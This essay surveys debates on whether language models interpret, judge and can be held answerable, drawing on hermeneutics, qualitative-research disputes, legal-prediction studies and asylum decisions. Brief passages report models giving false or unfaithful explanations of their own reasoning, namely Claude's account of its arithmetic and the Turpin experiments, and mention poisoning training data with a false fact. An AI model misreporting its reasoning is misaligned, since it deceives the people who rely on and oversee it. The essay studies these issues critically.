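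| Ambiguity sensitivity | The tool lists the points that the evidence leaves open | How she felt is on the list, unless she says |
| Plurality | Where the evidence allows, the tool gives at least two readings that differ in substance | The meeting may have been a comfort, a horror or both |
| Evidence discipline and traceability | Each claim has a passage to support it, or a label such as "uncertain" or "extrapolation" | "Must have provided comfort" needs one or the other |
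| Procedural reflexivity | The record shows a draft, specific criticisms and a revision that repairs the faults | A check finds no passage about comfort, and the claim goes |
| User appropriation | People can contest and change the reading, and a person signs off on important uses | The student rejects the reading and records her reasons |

The demand for evidence would have helped whether or not the transcript mentioned the gas chambers, because the claim about comfort went beyond the facts either way. But if the transcript didn't mention them, checking against it would not have supplied the missing information. For that, users need to know what the tool is working from. Razeghi proposes giving each tool an "artificial horizon", an explicit statement of its sources, scope and assumptions that users can inspect and challenge. For Burzlaff's class, it might state that the tool uses only transcripts.

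He also describes a procedure for decisions that are hard to reverse. People and the tool collect several readings, record the assumptions behind each, and compare the evidence. They then choose a reading, keep any disagreement on file, and record who authorised the decision. A curator might find this excessive for one caption but sensible for a permanent exhibition.

The paper reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence that people who followed the procedure would interpret better. Partial tests already exist for some of the criteria. For example, the AmbigQA benchmark uses ambiguous questions to check whether a system notices the ambiguity. Razeghi argues that standard scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an output with a reference text, often correlate only weakly with experts' judgements of meaning.

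Razeghi says he reserves the word "understanding" for people with a place in history. This is a choice of terms and doesn't prove that models lack understanding. But he also reports an argument by Pinell, who relies on Gadamer to deny that language models have acquired natural language. Pinell says they lack a connection with the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. Whether models understand is the question in dispute, so the argument has to rest on the other three claims.

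The practical proposal doesn't depend on whether a model can understand. Even if a model understood Samuel W. perfectly, the museum would still need somebody to defend the caption to his family. Being answerable for a reading is also different from understanding the text. A person can understand a poem without having to justify her reading to anybody, and an official can sign off on an interpretation she has never thought about.

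### Whether the systems themselves interpret

In *Computational hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) are more willing to credit generative systems with interpretation, arguing that the systems already "do" it, though not as people do, and could do it better. They call the systems "context machines" because the systems' basic task is to work out what should come next in a given context. This task raises three problems that interpreters have always faced: meaning depends on the situation, several readings can be valid at once, and valid readings can conflict.

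They compare the hermeneutic circle to self-attention, the mechanism by which a language model adjusts each token's vector based on other tokens. The comparison partly holds, because in both cases the treatment of a part depends on its surroundings. In most models that generate text, however, a token's vector draws only on the tokens before it. The officer's praise can't change the vectors already computed for "I did not groan". It can affect only what comes later, such as a comment the model generates on both sentences. A single pass through the text therefore doesn't reproduce what a reader does in going back to the first sentence with a new idea of the story, although a model that generates several drafts may come closer.

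Kommers and colleagues also see plurality in how a model assigns some probability to many possible next tokens. But "brave" and "courageous" may both be likely continuations without offering different interpretations. Token probabilities reflect both differences in wording and differences in meaning, and one would have to separate these before concluding that a model represented several interpretations at once.

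*Computational hermeneutics* is a perspective article and reports no experiment of its own. Its practical aim is to change the tests developers use. Most benchmarks assume each task has one correct answer. Kommers and colleagues think this makes no more sense for many cultural tasks than asking whether *Anna Karenina* is better than *Jane Eyre*. They want tests to run over several exchanges, include the people who use the system, and measure the cultural context as well as the output. They cite a benchmark of cultural expectations built on more than 10,000 human annotations, and research in which systems seemed social to users only after several turns of conversation.

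This applies better to Samuel W.'s testimony than to the reunion. If the survivor said where her brother was going, a test could mark "comforting reunion" wrong without any theory of culture. A good test of interpretation would therefore include both readings that the evidence rules out and readings that it leaves open, and would penalise a system for confusing them.

Like Kommers and colleagues, Razeghi wants to preserve alternative readings and to evaluate people and systems together. If one model reduced every testimony to "wartime trauma" and another picked up the officer's praise, Kommers and colleagues could say that the second interpreted better, while Razeghi would say that it supplied a better candidate. This difference is mostly verbal. They differ more in emphasis, since Razeghi's framework centres on the person who will answer for the reading, while *Computational hermeneutics*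 focuses on how to improve the systems and the tests.

A middle position compares models with scientific instruments, which shape what researchers can see through them. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, calls the models "hermeneutic instruments" and describes their training text as a distorted analogue of the history that shapes a human reader. In one study he cites, Naous and colleagues asked models to complete Arabic sentences about food, drink and personal names. Even models with extra training in Arabic favoured Western answers over Arab ones.

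These expectations resemble Gadamer's prejudices, since the models learned them from other people's writing and they affect how the models interpret every new text. But a reader's prejudices can change when a text contradicts them, and she brings the revised prejudices to the next text. A user can correct a model within a conversation, but the next user will meet the same expectations unless developers retrain the model or give it a record of the exchange.

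### The open letter on qualitative research

Researchers who study interviews have argued somewhat heatedly about this. In December 2025, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues published *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter on behalf of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. Its central claim, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, is that generative AI is "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis".

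Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who co-wrote the letter, are known for reflexive thematic analysis. Researchers using this method read interviews closely, attach codes to passages and develop themes from the codes, treating their own subjectivity as a resource. An analyst who has worked as a nurse may find loyalty in interviews about night shifts where a colleague finds exploitation, and each has to consider how her background led to her interpretation. In a passage quoted by Glessmer (2026), Braun and Clarke "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate". Braun, Clarke and their co-authors would therefore not be impressed by a model because its codes matched a human analyst's.

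According to an earlier blog post by Glessmer (2026), the letter gives three arguments: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research should be done by humans, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter out toxic content. The argument about method is more careful in the letter's abstract, which states that reflexive analysis requires a subjective, positioned and reflexive researcher, so using generative AI for it doesn't fit the method.

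If a model isn't such a researcher, it can't carry out reflexive analysis by itself. This conclusion depends on what the method is, so it needs no general theory of meaning. It doesn't rule out a researcher who has read every interview asking a model for passages that count against her theme. To rule that out too, the letter needs a further claim, perhaps that the model's suggestions would interfere with her own engagement with the material. That may be true, but it is a testable claim about what happens to researchers. The objections about workers and the environment would apply even if the tool improved her analysis.

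Evidence about models' explanations gives the letter some support. A reflexive researcher has to explain how she reached her interpretation, and a model's explanation can be false, as Claude's was when it described how it had added numbers. Zaghouani cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models prompts that steered them towards wrong answers. The models often gave plausible reasons for those answers without mentioning the prompts' influence. People are also poor judges of what influences them, which is one reason reflexive researchers routinely examine their own influences.

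At least four replies appeared in the same journal between February and June 2026. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes a categorical ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Binary Positions* that total rejection could stop methods from developing and cut qualitative research off from other fields. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer object in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* that generative AI is not a single method but many models, some of which researchers can configure themselves. They also think its sensitivity to context suits qualitative work.

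In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares the letter's concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but denies that they justify banning every use of generative AI. Greenhalgh separates analysis led by AI from analysis led by people and asks who has authority over the findings. This distinction seems the most useful one in the exchange, though it is hard to apply. A researcher who reads the interviews before consulting a model is probably still leading the analysis. If she starts from a generated list of themes and looks for quotations to match, the analysis may be led by AI even though she approves every theme.

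Comparisons of models with human coders don't resolve the dispute. Zaghouani cites Törnberg's finding that ChatGPT-4 was more accurate and more reliable than human classifiers, and other work in which models reached fair agreement with people when assigning labels from a fixed scheme. In such tasks, the categories and the standard for a correct label are already set, whereas reflexive researchers are trying to find out which categories are worth having. Zaghouani also reports that changing the prompt or the model version can alter a study's conclusions. A reflexive analyst's conclusions also depend on who she is, but she can argue, for example, that her years as a nurse helped her see something, while it would be odd to defend a theme by citing the wording of the prompt.

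Burzlaff's seminar comes closer to comparing readings, because students and tools worked on the same testimonies. But the students had the video and knew which reading was the machine's, and Burzlaff had designed the course so that they would see the tool fail. A fairer comparison would give some people only the transcripts, then ask other analysts to judge all the readings without knowing where they came from. These analysts would check which readings the passages support, which overlook something important, and which help them notice more in the interview.

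The interviewees should also judge the readings where possible, because they know better than anyone what they were trying to say. But they can be wrong about what the interview contains. The survivor who kept saying "no question about it" may never have noticed the habit, and an analyst who thought it important could still make her case from the recording.

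## Right verdicts and the reasons for them in law

A court has to decide between the two sides, whereas two researchers can publish different readings of the same interview without anyone having to choose between them. If a woman complains that her government fined her for a newspaper article, the judges have to decide whether she wins and give reasons that the losing side can challenge.

Suppose a longtime court clerk can predict nine verdicts out of ten from the names of the lawyers. If the court announced his predictions instead of deciding cases, most people would get the same result, but they would have no way to argue against it. A woman in a case against the government might show that a precedent doesn't apply to newspapers, or that the government misquoted her, but neither point would change a prediction based on who her lawyer is. A correct prediction alone is therefore not a judgment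 in the legal sense, because a judgment gives reasons that the parties can contest.

In experiments on legal prediction, an output usually counts as correct if it matches what a court decided. This standard is convenient because the verdicts are on record, but an output can match a verdict and still be wrong about the law. Higher courts overturn lower ones, and a model that agreed with the lower court would have counted as correct until the appeal.

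### Twenty-two cases from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 protects freedom of expression but allows some restrictions, so the Court asks four questions in order. Did the state interfere with someone's expression? Did the law provide for the interference? Did it serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime? And was it necessary in a democratic society, which mostly means proportionate to that aim?

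In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and the national law from recent Article 10 judgments and asked it to assess each case and decide whether the state had violated the article. They tried three prompts. The first set out no method, the second contained the four steps as written by a legal expert, and the third used a method that the model had first worked out from the Court's own guide to Article 10. Three senior law students then compared the model's assessments with the Court's in 22 distinct cases and rated how comprehensive each step was, from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step.

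| Prompt | Agreement with the Court's verdict | Students' mean rating for comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 0.82 | 3.95 |
| The expert's four steps | 0.77 | 4.45 |
| Method taken from the Court's guide | 0.77 | 4.22 |
| Always answering "violation" | 0.77 | (no reasoning to rate) |

The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so a program that always printed "violation" would have agreed with it 17 times. GPT-5.4 agreed with the Court 17 times under each of the longer prompts and 18 times under the plain one. The expert's steps raised the rating for reasoning by half a point but did not improve the verdicts. A difference of one case is too small to be meaningful, and these figures give no reason to think the model can tell a violation from a permissible restriction.

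Raina and colleagues also checked whether better reasoning went with correct verdicts. The reasoning's average rating was 4.27 when the model agreed with the Court and 4.20 when it didn't, and the correlation was only 0.08. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning essentially does not predict whether the verdict will match the Court's. But only about a fifth of the verdicts were wrong and nearly all the ratings were high, so a real connection would have been hard to detect.

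*Tergek v. Türkiye* concerned restrictions on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that these are riskier than published books, because someone can hide messages in a large pile of loose pages and staff can't reasonably be expected to check them all. It found the interference proportionate. The model's assessments missed this practical point under both prompts the students compared, and scored 2 for that step. The researchers suggest that the Court was drawing on tacit knowledge of what a prison needs to function.

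The model also had trouble with an earlier step in the same case. With the expert's prompt, it wrote that the evidence "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". An unlawful interference violates Article 10, so the analysis should have ended there. Instead, the model moved on to the next step without making a definite finding, which left a hint of unlawfulness that would be harder for a party to contest. It had given weight to a lower Turkish court's ruling that the country's Constitutional Court had overturned.

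Some of this was due to missing information, as it may have been with the survivor's transcript. The Court treated the interference as lawful because neither side disputed that it was. It knew this from the parties' submissions, which the researchers hadn't given to the model. A lawyer with the same documents might also have got that step wrong, though she would probably have given a definite answer.

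### How shallow is four out of five?

Raina and colleagues describe the model's reasoning as "substantively shallow", but the students' ratings average about 4 on a scale where 4 means good. The paper reports that all the scores fall between 3 and 4, although two of the three in its results table are above 4. The close reading of cases like *Tergek* is better evidence of shallow reasoning than the ratings are. Averaging over four steps hides a failure at the balancing that decides the case, because an assessment can still earn top marks for noticing that the state interfered and for naming a legitimate aim, which is often easy.

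The ratings also do little to separate one answer from another, because almost all of them are 4s or 5s. The students were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time, but on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.09 for comprehensiveness. The researchers explain that when ratings are this similar, people will often agree by chance alone. All three students did rank the expert's prompt first. Three language models that rated the same assessments agreed with one another more closely (0.41) but only weakly with the students, so their ratings reflected some shared standard that differed from the students'.

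The study covers one model, GPT-5.4, and one article of the convention. Two other limits should have made the task easier for the model. The Court published about half the cases before the model's knowledge cut-off, so some of the judgments may have been in its training text. The facts also came from the judgments themselves, so the judges had already heard both sides and decided what to include. Much of a judge's work is getting from two conflicting accounts to such a statement of facts. The model cited only paragraphs that existed and found most of the facts the Court had relied on, but it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, while the Court cited 13.

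A Polish experiment found a wider gap between knowing the law and writing a judgment. Researchers gave language models the exam for membership of the National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, which could search legal materials, scored up to 88.4 per cent on the knowledge test but only 37 out of 100 for a written ruling. The examiners, who included judges, said the ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". GPT-4.1 is older than GPT-5.4, and newer models may well do better.

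The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which sixteen American law professors rated short answers to 40 questions from contracts courses without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI answers higher than those written by other professors. But the answers were meant for students, and explaining to a student how courts have treated a kind of clause is different from deciding which of two companies has to pay.

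### A model takes the judges' test

The Strasbourg study used the Court's verdict as the standard. Other experiments have given judges and models the same case, varying the facts slightly between participants, to see what affects their decisions. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied how a weak precedent bore on the case and whether the papers made the defendant sympathetic, a legally irrelevant factor. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the sympathy.

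In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal that judges, 31 by their count, had decided in an experiment, and compared the decisions. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the defendant's character didn't, while the reverse was true of the judges. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided as the model did. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as irrelevant.

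Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, uses GPT-5 and a more ordinary dispute. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had asked 61 federal judges to decide a car accident case where the main question was which state's law applied. Suppose two people from Nebraska collide in Kansas. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which is Kansas. A South Dakota court must apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be Nebraska, where both parties live. Lawyers call Wyoming's test a rule and South Dakota's a standard, because South Dakota's leaves more to the judge.

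The judges followed the law in 52 per cent of their decisions and GPT-5 in all of them, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50. A score near 50 could come from consistently applying the wrong rule rather than from guessing. If half the cases were in Wyoming and half in South Dakota, someone who always applied the law of the place of the accident would get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong.

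### Error or judgement

Posner and Saran see the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because a person can break a rule that would lead to a bad decision. A Washington Post column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the result shows either that judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom, and that these may be the same thing.

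 The two experiments support different readings.

In the car accident case, most of the departures look like errors. Wyoming's rule leaves a judge nothing to weigh once she knows where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard does leave room, and a judge might reasonably think that the place of the accident matters most, so the "correct" answer in those cases is partly the experimenters' own reading. But the judges seem to have used that room more out of habit than out of mercy towards either party. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on a conflict-of-laws blog as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann report that judges who should have applied the newer standard tended to follow the older rule about the place of the accident. They found some bias towards plaintiffs but none towards the more sympathetic party.

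The other reading is more plausible in the war crimes appeal, because the precedent was weak and good judges can disagree about whether to follow a weak precedent. A model that follows it every time isn't clearly the better lawyer. The effect of sympathy is harder to defend. If a judge upholds a conviction partly because the defendant seems nasty, and says so, the defendant's lawyer can reply that this is irrelevant to the appeal. If she doesn't say so, her stated reasons are not the ones that decided the case, and the defendant is in much the same position as someone who loses because of the clerk's prediction.

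One could show the judges how the defendant's character had affected their decisions and ask whether they would write that into the opinion. A judge who would, and who could explain why it should count, was exercising judgement, while one who would be embarrassed had made a mistake.

Posner raised the same problem about models in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said it is unclear whether the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. In the Strasbourg study, GPT-5.4 used between about 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of internal reasoning per case, and OpenAI disclosed almost none of it. But Posner also described a gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they make them, so their stated reasons may not always be the real ones either. He called this the "paradox of the official story".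 The official story is the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, which models are trained on. An appeal court can check whether stated reasons are sound, whoever or whatever produced them, but only if somebody will stand by those reasons.

Consistency also matters, because a defendant whose sentence depends on which judge he gets has a real complaint. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and takes this as a sign of accuracy, while granting that nobody knows the correct sentence. But suppose three judges give the same offender two, four and six years. A program that always printed the average, four, would not deviate from it, but its output would not show whether the judge who gave two years had noticed something the others missed.

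The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman, as described on Jotwell, distinguish equitable justice, which people associate with individual hearings where a judge has some discretion, from codified justice, which applies standard procedures to a set of facts. The models in these experiments are good at codified justice. Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the first experiment. It suggests using models where strict application of rules is desirable, but Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubt there are many such cases.

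### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Judges have also used language models for a smaller task, interpreting a contract, a statute or another legal text. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique of the practice, traces the term for it, "generative interpretation", to a 2024 article by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman. The idea appeals particularly to textualists, who hold that a legal text means what an ordinary reader would take it to mean.

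*Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked a chatbot and called its answer helpful in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. The court decided the case on other grounds. Kieffaber (2025) nevertheless compared Newsom's concurrence to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov.

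Newsom proposed only that judges treat a model's output as one data point among several, and he pointed out that they already use discretion when they choose between dictionary definitions. According to techyes' *Ai judges arbitration*, he acknowledged that models make things up, that their training leaves out speech that never reaches the internet, and that litigants might try to manipulate them. In a second concurrence that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he repeatedly asked several models about the phrase "physically restrained" to see how much their answers varied.

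Repeating a question shows how much the answer depends on the random choice of tokens, but not how much it depends on the wording. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested the effect of wording by asking ChatGPT five legal questions in 2,000 versions each, and the answers changed with the phrasing. This is a serious problem for an answer used as a data point. Two lawyers using the same dictionary can argue about which definition fits, but if each asks a chatbot in her own words, they may bring different evidence about the same policy to court. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, use Newsom's two opinions as case studies and argue that better interfaces could make judges less likely to rely on such answers uncritically.

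A speaker on a panel reported in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* said that models fail an "ordinary reader test" because of random and arbitrary choices in their design. She also cited work by Google researchers on planting a false fact in models' training data for as little as $60.

Even if a model gave the same answer however anyone asked, it would still be unclear what the answer was evidence of. People who write about landscaping seldom mention trampolines. That could be because a trampoline isn't landscaping, or because few people sink one into their lawn, and we can't tell which from word frequency alone. Similarly, an ostrich is a bird, although most sentences about birds are about ones that fly. A chatbot does more than count words, and it will probably classify an ostrich as a bird. But its answers also reflect what developers rewarded after the first stage of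 training, so they aren't a sample of how the public uses a word.

Usage does not decide what a provision means either. The insurer wrote "landscaping" into a policy for a purpose, next to other terms, and courts in many countries resolve doubts about a policy in the customer's favour. Even if 55 per cent of people would call the trampoline landscaping, a judge must still decide what follows for this customer, the step Gadamer called application. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, accordingly reject the claim that models supply empirical evidence of meaning that makes judging more objective.

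The law professors Andrew Coan and Harry Surden make a similar point about constitutions in *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024). They argue that using AI to interpret a text only moves the value judgements to another stage, because someone still has to choose the model, write the prompt and decide whether ordinary meaning is the right thing to ask about. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, thinks that choosing a model can by itself amount to choosing between theories of contract. He suggests that parties who expect AI to help decide their disputes should name a "model of record" in advance. He works for a company that sells legal software, but his suggestion would at least make the choice visible to both sides.

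The same difficulty arises with words that are meant to leave room for judgement. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a Duke University study that compared chatbots with people on what is "reasonable", a test that courts use for contracts, accidents and much else. It reports that the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends. Agreement with people is a sensible standard if "reasonable" means what people generally think, but a less secure one if it means what they ought to do. For example, even if most drivers on a road are speeding, a court can still find that each of them drove unreasonably fast.

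### Laws that ChatGPT drafted

In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil adopted an act that ChatGPT had written. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, had typed a 49-word prompt and got a full draft with justifications within seconds. He told the other councillors only afterwards, because he thought they would otherwise have refused to vote on it. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) use the case to ask whether a system without intentions can make law.

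Many legal theorists would deny that a text drafted by ChatGPT can become law, because they think of a law as a text through which an authority expresses its will. Rabanos and Spaić start from the work of Joseph Raz, who held that an authority issues directives and claims that people should treat them as reasons to act. They accept that ChatGPT has no intentions, but they use its drafts to argue that law doesn't need an intention behind its creation. Custom is a familiar example, since it can become law without anyone deciding to create it.

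The Porto Alegre act doesn't show that much by itself. Politicians often vote for bills their staff wrote, and judges who look for the intention behind a statute usually look for the legislature's. The councillors did intend to adopt this text, although they were wrong about where it came from. Someone who reads a generated sentence and sends it as her own can mean it, and a council can presumably mean an act it adopts in the same way.

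A difficulty remains if the act has an exception that Rosário didn't ask for and no councillor noticed, and a resident's case depends on how far it extends. A textualist can read the words as she would read any others. A judge looking for the exception's purpose can check the prompt, which may be too short to mention it, and the debate, in which nobody discussed it. The justifications that came with the draft might give a purpose, but ChatGPT generated those as well. Human drafters also leave behind clauses that nobody can explain, but somebody once had a reason for them and might have told a colleague.

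Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold openly used ChatGPT to help write a bill on regulating AI. A clause in the bill attributes any errors to its human authors and not to the language model. This settles who is to blame for a badly drafted section, but not what the section was meant to achieve if none of those authors had thought about it.

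## Which steps of a decision need human judgement

A senator can accept the blame for a clause that a model drafted, and an official can sign a decision after a program has done almost all the work. The official would then be responsible for the result without having judged anything. Whether that is a problem depends on why we want a person involved and on what the program decided before the official signed.

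### Decisions that computers ought not to make

Joseph Weizenbaum came to this question through ELIZA, a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) explains that the keyword "everybody" ranked above "I", so a user who complained about everybody might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". People confided in the program, which startled Weizenbaum because he knew how little it did.

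In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct. He still thought people ought not to give computers such tasks. He wrote that computers would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024).

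It isn't obvious which bases he meant. Elsewhere in the book he says that a computer's decision is not a judgement, because it is a calculation with only one possible outcome. But a judge who applies Wyoming's rule about car accidents can also reach only one outcome, and nobody objects to that. The random element in a language model allows more than one outcome, but this hardly makes its decisions more acceptable.

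*A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum's (1976) reply to a hostile review, suggests a better answer. He sees no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain, but argues that its intelligence must remain alien to ours in some human affairs because it learns about the world through different experiences. For example, a machine deciding whether a father may see his children has never been a child. A language model has at least trained on what people have written about childhood, so its intelligence may be less alien than Weizenbaum expected, though it is still different from ours.

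McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, saw no objection to psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that a prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects. This is partly a prediction, and it may be false of many patients. Someone ashamed to tell another person about her drinking might prefer a program and feel no less human for using it. The objection is stronger when people can't choose, as when a program refuses a prisoner parole.

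### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers excel at, from judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He describes judgment in the abstract of a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that suits the situation. He thinks nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to it.

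In one of Brian Cantwell Smith's examples, quoted in drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the computer does so. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. Smith objects that the computer cannot distinguish the user's stick from whatever fits the description "what is in the drive".

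A programmer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, but a trickster could copy that too. The user wouldn't notice the swap either, but if told about it, she would say that her file was on the wrong stick. A current language model told the same story would probably output the same thing, so the example no longer shows a difference in what people and programs can say. For Smith, the difference is that someone with judgment is committed to getting the world right. When her description doesn't match the world, she corrects the description, and it matters to her that she does.

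The same distinction applies to decisions about people. An official can reach a decision that fits the file but not the applicant, for example because a clerk merged the records of two people with the same name. An official with judgment would notice that a 30-year-old seems to have an adult grandson and ask about it. Software could flag that mismatch too. If it does so reliably, the remaining disagreement is about whether caring makes a difference that no test of the software's performance would show.

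Smith's standard is also hard for people to meet. An official on her thirtieth case of the week may also be reckoning rather than judging, and Smith gives no rule for telling which tasks require judgement. His practical advice is easier to follow. He says that until machines can judge, people should use them only if they are prepared to take responsibility for the categories, inferences and data the machines rely on.

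### Competence, answerability and what people are owed

These arguments combine several reasons for keeping a person involved. The machine may do the work badly, and someone has to defend the decision and bear the consequences if it is wrong. The person affected may also be owed a human decision, even if a machine would have decided just as well.

Among the reasons for leaving a step to people, computers' lack of competence is the one that weakens as systems improve. Weizenbaum wrote that we should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom because we do not "now" know how to make them wise, and that "now" leaves him room to change his mind. Current models can summarise an interview, which ELIZA could not have done, and researchers can measure how well they do it.

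Making a program more accurate does not make anyone answerable for its decisions. In 1972, Weizenbaum complained that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'", which leaves people no basis for challenging it. But whether anyone is responsible depends on how an organisation arranges its work. A bank that lets a program refuse loans can still name a manager who must explain each refusal and can reverse it. So answerability requires a responsible person somewhere in the process, but not at every step.

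What people are owed depends on what is at stake. Few people feel wronged when a machine works out a parking fee. A woman who says that soldiers will kill her if she is sent home has a stronger claim to have a person hear her case. But if the claim is hers, she can presumably give it up, and might do so for a faster or more accurate answer. Those who insist on a human decision have to say how many extra mistakes they would accept to get one, and whether the people harmed by those mistakes would agree.

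### Whether a model could answer for its decisions

The case for a human decision-maker would be weaker if a model could itself be responsible for a decision. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that some hold that a system with a complex enough organisation could be a moral agent, while others reply that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

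Keshet (2026), one of the sceptics, argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that only an agent with commitments can be morally responsible, and that such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and must be able to regard its actions as its own. We don't blame a person for harm she causes during an epileptic seizure, because her movements don't express any commitment of hers. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks models are like the thermometer in this respect, and that picking tokens at random doesn't change this, because an output can be unpredictable without being a choice.

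Keshet anticipates the reply that free will needs only the right kind of causes, ones that respond to reasons. He accepts this but says models respond to statistical patterns and never recognise reasons as reasons. The way models generate text doesn't establish that by itself. Much of the rest of his argument depends on Searle and Harnad, so anyone who rejects their arguments will probably reject his too.

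His example about promises is more persuasive. In one conversation, a model may generate a claim that people ought to keep their promises, and in another, a justification for breaking them, and nothing binds it to either. People contradict themselves as well, but others can hold them to what they said, and they may lose a job or a friend over it.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability without raising questions about minds. An agent is accountable to a forum, such as a court, if the forum can ask it about its actions, discuss the answers with it and impose sanctions. Chatbots will answer any question about their outputs, but Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that such answers may be unreliable. Sanctions are even harder to apply. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that has refused the wrong people, but that is more like repairing a machine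 than punishing someone.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) is more favourable to holding machines accountable. When an AI agent can cause serious harm and may have no human operator, it would be useful to be able to hold the agent, or something associated with it such as its owner, accountable. The law already treats companies similarly: they aren't people, but they have assets that a court can seize. An agent with its own funds might likewise compensate a victim. Money would help a man whose car was damaged, but a refugee wrongly sent home needs someone with the authority to bring her back.

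*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues against treating an AI system as a moral agent, because people can change its characteristics by upgrading, attacking or instructing it. It concludes that public bodies must place AI systems within complete networks of human moral agency.

Human networks can also leave nobody responsible, so adding people to a process doesn't guarantee that anyone answers for it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses such "responsibility gaps" in group decisions. Suppose three officials decide an asylum claim, which succeeds only if the applicant is both truthful and in danger. Anna thinks she is truthful and in danger. Ben thinks she is truthful but safe, and Carla thinks she is in danger but lying. If they vote on each question separately, she wins both votes by two to one and gets asylum, although Ben and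 Carla would each have refused it. Each official can say that the result wasn't their decision. The same paper cites Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who proved that a procedure of roughly this kind can avoid both gaps and fragmented responsibility only if a single person determines the outcome.

### Seven steps in an asylum claim

Some parts of a decision may need a person while others do not. To qualify as a refugee, someone must have a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion. The table divides the decision about one woman's refugee claim into steps and gives the strongest reason for having a person at each.

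| Step | In her case | Strongest reason for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Asking whether she would be in danger, rather than whether her story is tidy | Someone must answer for the choice of question |
| Choosing what counts as evidence | Deciding whether to consider her cousin's text messages | Someone must answer for what is left out |
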